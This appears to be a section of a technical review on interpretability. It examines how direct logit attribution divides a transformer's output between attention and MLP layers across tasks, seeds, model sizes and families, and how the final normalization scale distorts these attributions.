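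In the second task, the model has to answer a question without using the expected word, such as naming the capital of France without saying "Paris". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 of these prompts, all with one-word answers. The component figures cover the 903 prompts on which the model would have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the prohibition. With the prohibition, it still gave the word on 438 of them.

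In the last of the model's 28 layers, the contributions to the forbidden word's logit were:

| Outcome | Attention | MLP | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | −1.2 | +9.7 | 8.5 |
| Model uses the word | −0.8 | +12.4 | 11.6 |

Whether the model succeeds or fails, the MLP layer pushes strongly towards the forbidden word and attention pushes weakly against it. The sums for the two outcomes differ by 3.1, and the MLP layer accounts for 2.7 (87%) of that difference. The split therefore varies with the outcome even when the model, the instruction and the type of question stay the same. A study that kept only the prompts on which a model succeeded would miss this variation.

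These figures come from one layer, so they provide little evidence about the whole model. Rana also used the raw logit, so some of the MLP layer's +9.7 or +12.4 could be a boost that many tokens share.

The signs are opposite in the two tasks partly because the targets differ. Gao and Gao measured support for the right label, whereas Rana measured support for the word the model was supposed to avoid, so a negative contribution from attention in Rana's task helps the model follow the instruction.

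### Small models trained for one task

Researchers can examine a split more closely in a small model trained for the purpose. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time. Each output token names a cell and a digit, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. The model solved 97.5% of the test puzzles.

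Many heads in the middle layers concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes of the grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow used DLA on 6,400 puzzles and found that these heads lower the logits of digits already in those regions and raise the logits of missing digits. To check this, they replaced the outputs of three of these heads with averages, and the logits of illegal placements in each head's region rose by 0.94 to 1.69.

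The last MLP layer has a different role. It contains 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Before this layer, the correct digit already ranks first among the cell's nine digits in 98.77% of about 1.07 million cases. Each of the 91 neurons adds about 3.00 to the logits of all nine digits in its cell, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 between digits, and almost nothing to the logits of other empty cells.

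Whether these neurons matter therefore depends on which wrong token is used in the logit difference. If the wrong token is another digit in the same cell, their contribution almost cancels, and the difference is attributed to the components that ruled out the other digits. If the wrong token belongs to another cell, the neurons' whole boost counts. Both comparisons are relevant to the task, because the model has to choose which cell to fill next as well as which digit to put there.

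However, the figure of 3.00 is unsuitable for calculating a share. Kniazev and Fijalkow obtained it from the neurons' output weights rather than from their contributions on particular puzzles, so it probably leaves out how strongly the neurons fire. When they replaced the relevant neurons' activations with averages, the logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4. No later layers can amplify this effect, although the final normalization can alter it.

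The order of the training data can also change which components produce an answer. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. Each prompt shows four strings of five symbols, each followed by either its first or its last symbol. The model has to infer the rule from these examples and apply it to a fifth string.

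Bruijns and colleagues trained 100 models on an equal mix of the two tasks, and another 100 on a mix that started at 90% copy-last examples and fell gradually to 50%. Within each group, the models differed only in their random starting point. All 100 models trained on the changing mix learned to handle new examples of both tasks, but only 22 of those trained on the constant mix did. The analysis of components covers only models with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks.

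On 500 new sequences, DLA showed that in the model trained on the constant mixture, the second attention layer contributed strongly to the right answer on both tasks, while the second MLP layer contributed almost nothing on copy-last. In the model trained on the changing mixture, the second attention layer contributed mostly on copy-first and the second MLP layer mostly on copy-last. Averaging over the two tasks would hide this specialization.

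Ablation gave further evidence of the difference. In the constant-mixture models, replacing the second attention layer's output with its average value reduced accuracy to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last. In the changing-mixture models, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last.

On copy-last, DLA credits the second MLP layer with an answer that the first attention layer had already found. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the attention layer writes the answer into the residual stream, where the MLP layer reads it. The MLP layer gets the credit because its output reaches the unembedding directly in the form of the right token. The reverse happens in the Colosseum example, where a head gets the credit for a fact that earlier MLP layers retrieved.

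The result shows that the architecture and the task together do not always determine the split. The models are tiny and the tasks artificial, so we can't infer from it how much training order affects a commercial language model. In rare settings, models trained with a constant mixture also developed separate components for the two tasks, so specialization does not always require a changing mixture.

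An MLP layer also dominated in the 50 small transformers that classify elliptic curves.

### Shared components and different splits

The split can differ between two tasks even if a model uses many of the same heads for both. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares indirect object identification with a task that lists several objects and their colours, then asks for the colour of one of them. In a larger GPT-2 model than the one Wang and colleagues studied, the circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads.

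The researchers then adjusted four heads to make the circuit for coloured objects behave more like the one for names. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the two tasks share components, but it also indicates that those components worked differently on each task before the adjustment.

Two tasks' circuits can overlap completely and still have different splits, because overlap measures only which components the circuits share, and a split depends on how much each component contributes. Suppose the same heads add 3 to the logit difference on two tasks, and the MLP layers add 1 on one task and 9 on the other. Attention's share is then 75% on the first task and 25% on the second. In practice, the heads' contributions can also change, because the heads attend to different tokens and read different information from them.

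Later work with more tasks found a different pattern of sharing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares each task's circuit with those for five other tasks, in several models including Gemma 2 2B. The vast majority of shared components are MLP layers. Attention heads appear mainly among the components found in only one of the two circuits being compared, and mostly in the larger circuits.

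The counts do not show that MLP layers contribute a stable amount while attention accounts for the differences between tasks. The ranking compares whole MLP layers with single heads, so an MLP layer is more likely to enter every circuit simply because it is a larger part of the model. Even an MLP layer that belongs to every circuit can promote the answer strongly on one task and oppose it on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reports that the fraction of shared components depends on the method used to rank them.

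### Which results are comparable

The table lists the dominant components for each task. "Dominant" refers only to the parts the researchers measured, and most rows do not cover the whole output.

| Task | Model | Measure | Dominant components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Pythia-2.8b | Share of the mean-centred logit, some suppressive components omitted | Attention heads, 69%; MLP layers, 30% |
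| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Effect on the logit difference, including paths through MLP layers | Name mover heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Contribution to each year's logit, without normalization | Late MLP layers |
| Arithmetic | Several language models | Mainly interventions on components | Late MLP layers, using information that attention supplies |
| Labels from examples | A 36-layer model with 3 to 4 billion parameters | Direct contributions of selected layers | Late attention layers |
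| Forbidden words | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raw logit of the forbidden word, last layer only | MLP layer |
| Elliptic curves | 50 small transformers trained for the task | Share of variance in the logits | One MLP layer |
| Sudoku | 8-layer transformer trained for the task | Contributions of selected heads and neurons to placement logits | Heads for ruling out digits; last-layer MLP neurons for choosing the cell |
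| Copying, constant mixture | Two-layer transformers trained for the task | Correct token's logit | Second attention layer on both tasks |
| Copying, changing mixture | Two-layer transformers trained for the task | Correct token's logit | Second attention layer on copy-first; second MLP layer on copy-last |

The last two rows allow the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture, tasks and measure but differ in the training mixture. Raw logits can shift between separately trained models without affecting their predictions, but such a shift is unlikely to explain the change in roles, because the ablation results show the same change.

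The indirect object identification and greater-than rows use the same model but different measures, so readers can compare which components stand out but not the percentages. Within single rows, readers can compare the relations in factual recall, or Rana's two outcomes. No two rows from different language models share a measure, so subtracting one row's percentages from another's would mix the effects of the task, the model and the method.

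## How the split differs between models

To test whether the model affects the split, researchers have to change the model while keeping the task and the measure fixed. Models can differ in their initial random weights, amount of training, size and family (a series of models that one developer builds to a similar design).

Several studies compare models by their circuits, but two models with the same circuit can have different splits, just as two tasks can.

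### Random seeds

The random seed is a number that sets a model's starting weights. Training several models that differ only in seed is the closest one can get to repeating an experiment. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* does this with 50 models that classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. Each model has two layers of four heads and about 500,000 parameters.

Any two of these models gave the same answer on more than 98.8% of the test curves, but they differed a lot internally. When the weights of two models were mixed in varying proportions, accuracy at the worst proportion fell to between 11% and 82%, depending on the pair. Some of this drop is expected, because reordering a layer's neurons changes its weights but not its output, and the paper does not line up the neurons before mixing. The models' attention heads also differed. Each curve enters the model as a sequence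 of 128 numbers, and heads in the first layer mostly attend more to prime positions than to composite ones, by an average ratio of about 2 in one model and 50 in another.

Despite these differences, the second MLP layer made the largest direct contribution across the 50 models. This is good evidence that the ranking of components is stable, but weaker evidence that the split is stable, because the published ratios are averages reported without any measure of variation between models.

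Whether the MLP layers dominate also depends on the measure. The heads account for less than 15% of the variance, but their absolute share is probably much larger. If the published figure for a head is an average over all eight, the heads together contribute 8 / 7.5 = 1.07 times as much as the second MLP layer, and the two MLP layers together contribute 1 + 1 / 3.2 = 1.31 times as much as the second alone. Attention's absolute share would then be 1.07 / (1.07 + 1.31), or about 45%.

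Two seeds could also agree on the average over all curves and still differ on rank-0 or rank-1 curves taken separately. In the model that the paper analyses most closely, 20 neurons in the second MLP layer together add 9.71 to the logit difference (rank 0 minus rank 1) on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The model answers "rank 1" only if the logit difference is negative, so for that answer other components or biases must outweigh the 1.19. The signed share of these neurons is therefore positive on typical rank-0 curves and negative on typical rank-1 curves.

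Different seeds do not always lead to the same solution. Most of the models that Bruijns and colleagues trained on the constant mixture never learned to handle new examples of both copying tasks, but others that differed only in their seeds did. There is little reason to expect a model that learned a general rule to have the same split as one that did not. Both results come from small transformers trained for one purpose, so they do not show how much the split would vary between seeds of a language model.

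### Training stage and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their tasks included indirect object identification and greater-than. Models of different sizes developed the abilities these tasks require, and the kinds of component behind them, after similar amounts of training text. The heads doing a given job could change as training continued, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

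This result concerns the algorithm rather than the split, though it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to apply findings from a small model to a larger one. When one head takes over from another, attention's total stays the same if the new head contributes as much as the old one. But if the new head contributes half as much and an MLP layer makes up the rest, the split changes even though the algorithm may look the same. Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have larger circuits, and that circuit size could fluctuate considerably during training.

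Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, raises a separate problem because it can change the logit difference itself. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used 100 true-or-false questions to compare Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the median logit difference between "true" and "false" was near zero at every size, whichever answer was right. After tuning, the logit differences for questions whose answer was "true" separated from those for questions whose answer was "false", and more so in larger models.

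Signed shares are unstable when the total is this small, so comparing the split on these questions before and after tuning could be misleading. Using a task that the untuned model can already do would avoid the problem.

### Number comparison across families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, tested six models on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Four are Qwen models from Alibaba with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the other two are Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. All six gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 98% of 1,000 prompts.

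To find the components responsible, Bhardia and colleagues used activation patching. They took a prompt whose answer is "Yes", swapped the two numbers so that the answer became "No", and then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. A score of 0 means that the copy had no effect on the logit difference, and a score of 1 means that it restored the original difference completely. The two highest-scoring heads in each model were:

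| Model | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two of these heads appear to produce the answer. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. The "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped just before the layer with the key heads and formed separate groups just after it. In Llama, the groups were already separate at layer 13, two layers before the highest-scoring head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, while the highest-scoring head is in layer 25. In these two models, the heads seem to pass on a result that earlier components computed.

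Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit is localized in Qwen and distributed in Llama and Gemma, partly because they see no head in either of the latter that stands out sharply from the rest. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, where the top head scores 2.6 times as high as the runner-up, a wider lead than in any Qwen model. The early separation of the groups is better evidence for a difference between families. But family may not be the only cause, since Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the study and the only two it labels as instruction-tuned.

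The study applies DLA only to single MLP neurons, and only in Qwen models, so it doesn't provide a split to compare across models. Its neuron figures show that the same kind of circuit can make different direct contributions. In Qwen2.5-3B, one key head is the main input to a layer-30 neuron that adds 2.34 towards "Yes", and the other is the main input to a layer-31 neuron that adds 2.23 towards "No". DLA counts both amounts as MLP contributions, although they depend on signals from attention.

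Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B have similar circuits, in which attention heads feed MLP neurons that push in opposite directions. But the six neurons with the largest scores add up to 3.9 towards "Yes" in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.5 towards "No" in Qwen3-1.7B. These neurons are a tiny part of the MLP layers, so the full totals could be closer together or further apart. The similar circuits are therefore not enough to infer a similar split.

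### Recalled facts against statements in the prompt

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, come closest to a measured comparison of attention and MLP layers in two language models. They studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete this with "Apple", recalled from training, or "Google", copied from the prompt. They used 10,000 such prompts with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and repeated the analysis with Pythia-6.9B.

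For each attention layer and each MLP layer, they multiplied the output at the last position by the unembedding and subtracted the contribution to the true answer from the contribution to the false one:

Δ = contribution to "Google" − contribution to "Apple"

This is DLA on a logit difference, although the formula leaves out the final normalization. A positive Δ means the layer favours copying, and a negative Δ means it favours the fact.

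GPT-2 small preferred the false answer on 96% of the prompts. The first five layers contributed almost nothing to the difference. In almost all later layers, attention had a larger Δ than the MLP. The last attention layer favoured the fact, with a Δ of about −0.8. Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the network's total contribution in favour of the fact. They lowered the logit of the false answer and did little to raise the logit of the true one.

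Attention seems to have a larger influence than the MLP layers in both Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, its influence is mainly in earlier layers, and the MLP layers near the end add more to the true answer. In GPT-2 small, the late MLP layers on the whole weakly favour the false answer. The late MLP layers' signed share may therefore be positive in Pythia-6.9B and negative in GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues plot the contributions layer by layer and do not add them up, so neither model has a published percentage.

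Using the logit difference can also affect the split. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the logits of both answers are around 15, so most of each logit cancels in the subtraction, including any general boost to company names. Chughtai and colleagues counted such boosts and also found a larger share for attention in a Pythia model. The subtraction is therefore less likely to be the only reason for attention's lead in Pythia, although the two studies used different prompts.

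### Repeating the comparison

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated these experiments and extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt in the original data was supposed to concern a fact that the model could recall when nothing contradicted it. They found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on 9,137. They then built new sets of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama, using only facts that the model could recall.

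Attention still contributed more than the MLP layers after the correction in both of the original models. In GPT-2 small, attention's Δ peaked at about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9, while the MLP layers' Δ peaked at about 0.7. These are single-layer values, so they don't establish a 65/35 split. In Pythia, the contributions were smaller and spread over more layers.

In Llama, neither the attention nor the MLP layers contributed much before about layer 23 of 32, and the last layer alone accounted for roughly half of the final logits of both answers. The last layer would therefore largely determine the split between attention and MLPs in Llama, whereas many layers affect it in Pythia. Dotsinski and colleagues plot both types of layer for Llama but draw no conclusion about which contributes more.

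The other large difference concerned individual heads. Ortu and colleagues had increased the share of factual answers by multiplying, by five, the attention that a few heads paid to the false answer. Dotsinski and colleagues tried the same with Llama's two strongest fact-favouring heads:

| Model | Heads changed | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 | 4% | 50% |
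| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 15% | 22% |

Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama divides the work among more heads or direct contributions fail to pick out the heads that matter. We can infer little about attention as a whole from this failure, because many weak heads can together contribute as much as a few strong ones.

The prompt's wording also mattered. Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The model could then no longer complete the second sentence by repeating the first. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 49.8% of these prompts, up from 5% with the original wording, and the average logits of the two answers were almost equal. In Pythia, the true answer had the higher average logit, reversing the original result.

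This change would distort a signed split even if every layer kept its role, because the average total is now near zero in GPT-2 small and has changed sign in Pythia. If attention still favoured the false answer overall in Pythia, its signed share would become negative. Yet Dotsinski and colleagues report that the general way the two answers compete stayed the same in all three models.

Even the opening word affected GPT-2 small's share of factual answers, which was 5.0% with "Redefine", 1.9% with "Review" and 6.4% with "Assess". After the change to the two heads, the shares were 46%, 31% and 49%, respectively.

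The subject matter made a larger difference. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers, and most of these asked which company makes a product. The product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Changing the two heads made the true answer more common than the false one only for cars, computers and telecommunications. In all other subject areas, such as celebrities' nationalities, the false answer remained more common. The heads with the largest contributions also differed somewhat between areas.

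None of these tests of wording and subject matter compares attention's share with the MLP layers' share, so they do not overturn the original finding about the two types of layer. But they do give a reason to doubt how widely it applies. When a prompt contains both the false answer and the true one, much of the task is moving a word from one position to another, which only attention heads can do. Attention's lead in GPT-2 small may therefore be partly due to prompts that favor attention.

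### Models that agree on answers

Chlenski and colleagues made a much broader but different kind of comparison, asking when measurements on an open model, whose weights anyone can inspect, also hold for a closed one. They used eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models do not give users the probabilities the method requires.

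The main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, each with a passage of text. For each of 3,270 questions, Chlenski and colleagues recorded the logit difference between "true" and "false". Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the logit difference changed. They measured how well one model's results predicted another's using r², the fraction of the variation in one set of results that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

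The study deletes input text and reports no split between attention and MLP layers, so it provides only indirect evidence about the split. Suppose attention always supplies three quarters of the logit difference in one model, and the MLP layers do in another. If both models have the same logit difference on every prompt, with or without the deletions, r² is 1 in both tests even though the splits are opposite. Two models could also both have a 75/25 split on the full prompts but rely on different sentences. The study can show whether agreement on answers is a good sign of deeper agreement between models.

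Across all pairs of models, the median r² was .718 for the logit differences (range .097 to .956) and .451 for the responses to deleted sentences (range .031 to .826). Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had the highest agreement on both. The smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens, so models from the same family did not always agree well. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, had an r² of .852 for the logit differences.

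Chlenski and colleagues compared the .451 with a noise floor of .175, which they found by shuffling the responses, and a ceiling of at least .913, which they found by repeating measurements five times. The models' responses to deleted sentences therefore have a good deal in common, but far less than they could given the measurement noise. When the researchers deleted single words instead, in a sample of 10,000 deletions per model, the median fell to .168, while agreement on the logit differences stayed at .719.

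The gap between the two kinds of agreement comes largely from pooling questions with different answers. Most of the models give positive logit differences when the answer is "true" and negative ones when it is "false", and this alone produces a high r². For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was .66 over all questions but only .42 and .35 within the two groups. The medians over all pairs of models show the same pattern:

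| Questions | r² for logit differences | r² for responses to deleted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| Answer is "true", both models correct | .214 | .559 |
| Answer is "false", both models correct | .197 | .508 |

On questions that both models answered correctly, the order reverses, and the models are more alike in which sentences matter than in how confident they are. Chlenski and colleagues present this as a diagnostic, because the selection keeps only cases where both logit differences have the same sign. The reversal still rules out the simple reading of the headline figures that models generally share answers but not the reasons for them.

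Pooled results on three other sets of questions were similar. On WinoGrande, which tests the interpretation of ambiguous sentences, the medians were .224 for logit differences and .152 for responses to deletions. Across all test settings, agreement was higher on logit differences than on responses to deletions in 360 of 385 comparisons between two models.

Changing the instructions before a question affected models less consistently than deleting text did. On 400 difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the standard instructions with ten alternatives raised the mean r² for the logit differences from .385 to .480. But the changes the new instructions caused in one model barely predicted the changes in another (mean r² = .092).

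Agreement also varied between questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. The prediction was right 82% of the time for the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47% of the time for the rest. For that same third, chance would have been right 29% of the time, and a simple method based on shared words was right 63% of the time.

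For the open models, Chlenski and colleagues could look further inside. Deleting a sentence changes the final normalized vector z by some amount Δz. With v as the unembedding vector of "true" minus that of "false", the logit difference changes by

Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

where ‖Δz‖ is the length of the change and the cosine measures how closely it points along v. The models agreed well on the length, with a median r² of .843, but poorly on the cosine, at .201. A deletion that disturbed one model's final vector a lot usually did the same in another model, but the two disturbances often had different effects on the answer.

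This matters for DLA because a component's direct contribution is also a dot product with v. Components in two models can have outputs of similar size but make different contributions if those outputs point in different directions relative to v. Similar attention patterns don't show that contributions are similar either. Attention to each sentence, averaged over heads and layers, was strongly correlated across the open models (median r² = .904). Yet one model's attention to a sentence explained almost none of the variation in how another model responded when that sentence was deleted (median r² = .002).

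## What the final normalization leaves out

DLA holds σ fixed, although every component helps determine it. A component can therefore change a logit through its effect on σ, which DLA does not count.

### From the residual stream to the normalized vector

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ mainly in whether they subtract the mean before dividing by σ. For example, with no gain or constant in either, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector (1, 2, 3, 6), which is 3, to get (−2, −1, 0, 3). It then divides by σ, the root mean square of these new entries (1.87), to get (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides the original entries by their own root mean square (3.54) to get (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70).

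Only the division by σ is nonlinear. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the mean subtraction, the gain and the constant can be folded into neighbouring layers in advance, whereas the model has to compute σ anew at every position. The division also means that the overall length of the stream doesn't affect the logits, since doubling every entry also doubles σ.

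DLA uses the σ the model computed because, with any other fixed value, the contributions would not sum to the model's logit. GPT-2 also normalizes the input to every attention and MLP layer, but those steps change what later layers compute, so they are part of a component's indirect effect.

### The exact change in a logit

To find a component's exact direct effect, subtract its output c from the final stream z, leave all other components as they were, and compute σ again. Call the new value σ′. The logit drops by

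drop = (z · u) / σ − ((z − c) · u) / σ′

Adding and subtracting ((z − c) · u) / σ splits this into two parts:

drop = (c · u) / σ + ((z − c) · u) × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The DLA is (c · u) / σ. The rest is a rescaling term, which also equals L′ × (σ′/σ − 1), where L′ is the logit after the removal. With LayerNorm, the formula holds after subtracting the means from z and c, apart from the added constant. If the removal shrinks the stream and L′ is positive, the rescaling term is negative, so the component had been lowering the logit by lengthening the stream. If the component points against the rest of the stream, removing it lengthens the stream and the term's sign reverses.

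Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), RMSNorm has no learned gain, and the unembedding vector is (1, 0). Then σ is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, and the logit is 3/σ ≈ 0.849. One component wrote (0, 4), which is orthogonal to the unembedding vector, so its DLA is zero. Removing this component's output leaves (3, 0), for which σ′ is about 2.12, and the logit rises to 3/σ′ ≈ 1.414.

| Component | DLA | Rescaling term | Drop when removed |
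|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | −0.566 | −0.566 |
| Sum | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The DLA figures add up to the logit, but the exact direct effects add up to only a third of it. Exact direct effects are each correct for a single removal, but they do not divide the logit into parts.

DLA can also give a component too much. If two components each write (1.5, 2), the final vector is again (3, 4), and each has a DLA of 0.424. Yet removing either one leaves a vector that points the same way, so the logit stays at 0.849. (Such an offset is one source of self-repair, the tendency of a model to make up for an ablated component.)

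Chlenski and colleagues used the same formula to split the effect of deleting a sentence from a prompt into a direct term and a rescaling term. In the open models, the absolute size of the rescaling term was 6.0 to 16.2% of the direct term, with no clear trend across models from 3 billion parameters upwards. The two terms had opposite signs in about half the cases, so the rescaling probably doesn't bias the results in one direction.

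These percentages are for deleted text and may be too low for removed components. After text is deleted, the model recomputes every layer and ends with the residual stream of an ordinary, slightly shorter prompt. But subtracting a whole layer's output from the final residual stream can leave a vector whose length the model would never produce.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing σ. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. They call these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens.

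GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. This makes the residual vector longer and raises σ, which shrinks the contributions of all other components by the same factor. The model becomes less confident but still ranks the same token first. For example, if the top token's logit is 4 higher than the runner-up's, the top token is about 55 times as probable. If a neuron raises σ by 25%, the difference falls to 3.2 and the ratio to about 25.

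Stolfo and colleagues measured this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and recording the absolute change in loss, once with σ recomputed and once with σ held fixed. In GPT-2 small, the two changes were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the change with σ fixed was a small fraction of the change with σ recomputed. Stolfo and colleagues note that DLA would miss this mechanism.

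Changes in σ account for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. They compared two versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, one of which was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That version's unembedding responded more weakly in its least sensitive directions, which would leave more room for entropy neurons.

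Attention heads can use this route too. When a passage repeats, induction heads help GPT-2 small predict the next token with high confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. When Stolfo and colleagues fixed that neuron at its average activation from the first pass, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Forcing one induction head to attend only to the first token considerably reduced the neuron's activation. The head therefore promotes the repeated token and also, through the neuron, limits the model's confidence in it. DLA measures the promotion but doesn't attribute the reduced confidence to either the head or the neuron.

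### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If σ were constant, the rescaling term would vanish and DLA would equal the exact direct effect. Baroni and colleagues created such models by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a fixed number, its average over the tokens in a training batch, and kept the linear steps.

Removing all the normalizations at once broke the models irreparably. They were therefore removed one at a time, first those in front of the MLP layers and then those in front of attention, and the model was trained briefly after each removal. An extra penalty during training discouraged differences in σ between positions. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

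The table gives the loss on text from The Pile, a large public dataset, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in the retraining data. The middle column is for a control model trained for the same number of steps with LayerNorm.

| Model | Original | Retrained with LayerNorm | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
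| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The largest increase in loss over the original, 0.096 in GPT-2 medium, means that the model gives the correct token about 9% less probability on average (by the geometric mean). GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130 on the unfiltered text, but its median loss of 1.09 was close to the original's 1.01, so a small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident must account for the high mean. Longer training didn't close the gap to the control models.

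Baroni and colleagues then measured how far DLA departs from the exact direct effect. They computed both for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average absolute size of the exact effect:

| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
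|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Retrained with LayerNorm | 58% | 39–75% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the formula, so it is only a check on the code. The 49% is more informative, and much larger than the range for deleted sentences. It is an average over all heads on ordinary text, where most heads probably contribute little to any given token. For such a head, the effect of even a slight change in σ can be large compared with its DLA. The figure is less informative about a head that strongly promotes the answer on a chosen task.

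Baroni and colleagues' result also doesn't apply directly to the shares DLA assigns to different components, because they tested single heads and no MLP layers, and used one logit rather than a logit difference. They found no consistent proportion between the size of DLA's error and the size of the effect. If DLA had been wrong by the same factor for every component, the shares would still be correct.

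A researcher could avoid the problem by measuring splits in the models without LayerNorm, but those splits may not hold for the original models because the two work differently internally. Without LayerNorm, the share of heads that direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss, which supports the account given by Stolfo and colleagues. The model's predictions also became more confident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

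### Averaging the gradient over each update

Another remedy leaves the model unchanged but changes the direction used to measure each contribution. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) developed it in *READ* for VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers built from recurrent blocks instead of attention layers. Each block adds its output to a residual stream, which passes through a final normalization before classification, so the same mathematics applies.

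They begin with the gradient of the logit, the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the logit fastest. With ẑ as z divided by its length, the gradient is

(u − (u · ẑ) ẑ) / σ

This is the direction DLA uses, u/σ, minus its component along the stream. Changes along the stream alter only the stream's length, which the normalization cancels. In VideoMamba, the removed component was 32 to 44% as long as u/σ.

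However, the gradient at the final stream is accurate only for small contributions, and a typical block moved the stream by 24% of its length. The first block moved it by 97%. The gradient also can't be used to calculate each component's share of the total, because it is at right angles to the sum of all the components, so their contributions always add up to zero. At (3, 4), for example, it gives the component (3, 0) a contribution of 0.543 and the component (0, 4) a contribution of −0.543.

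Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient of the normalized logit along the straight line from the stream before a block's update to the stream after it. The dot product of this average with the update exactly equals the change in that logit across the block. Summed over all blocks, these changes equal the final logit minus the logit that the embedding alone would produce.

A block's credit is thus the difference between two successive logit lens readings, each with its own σ. The averaged direction adds a way to divide that difference among the block's parts, which in a language model could be heads or neurons.

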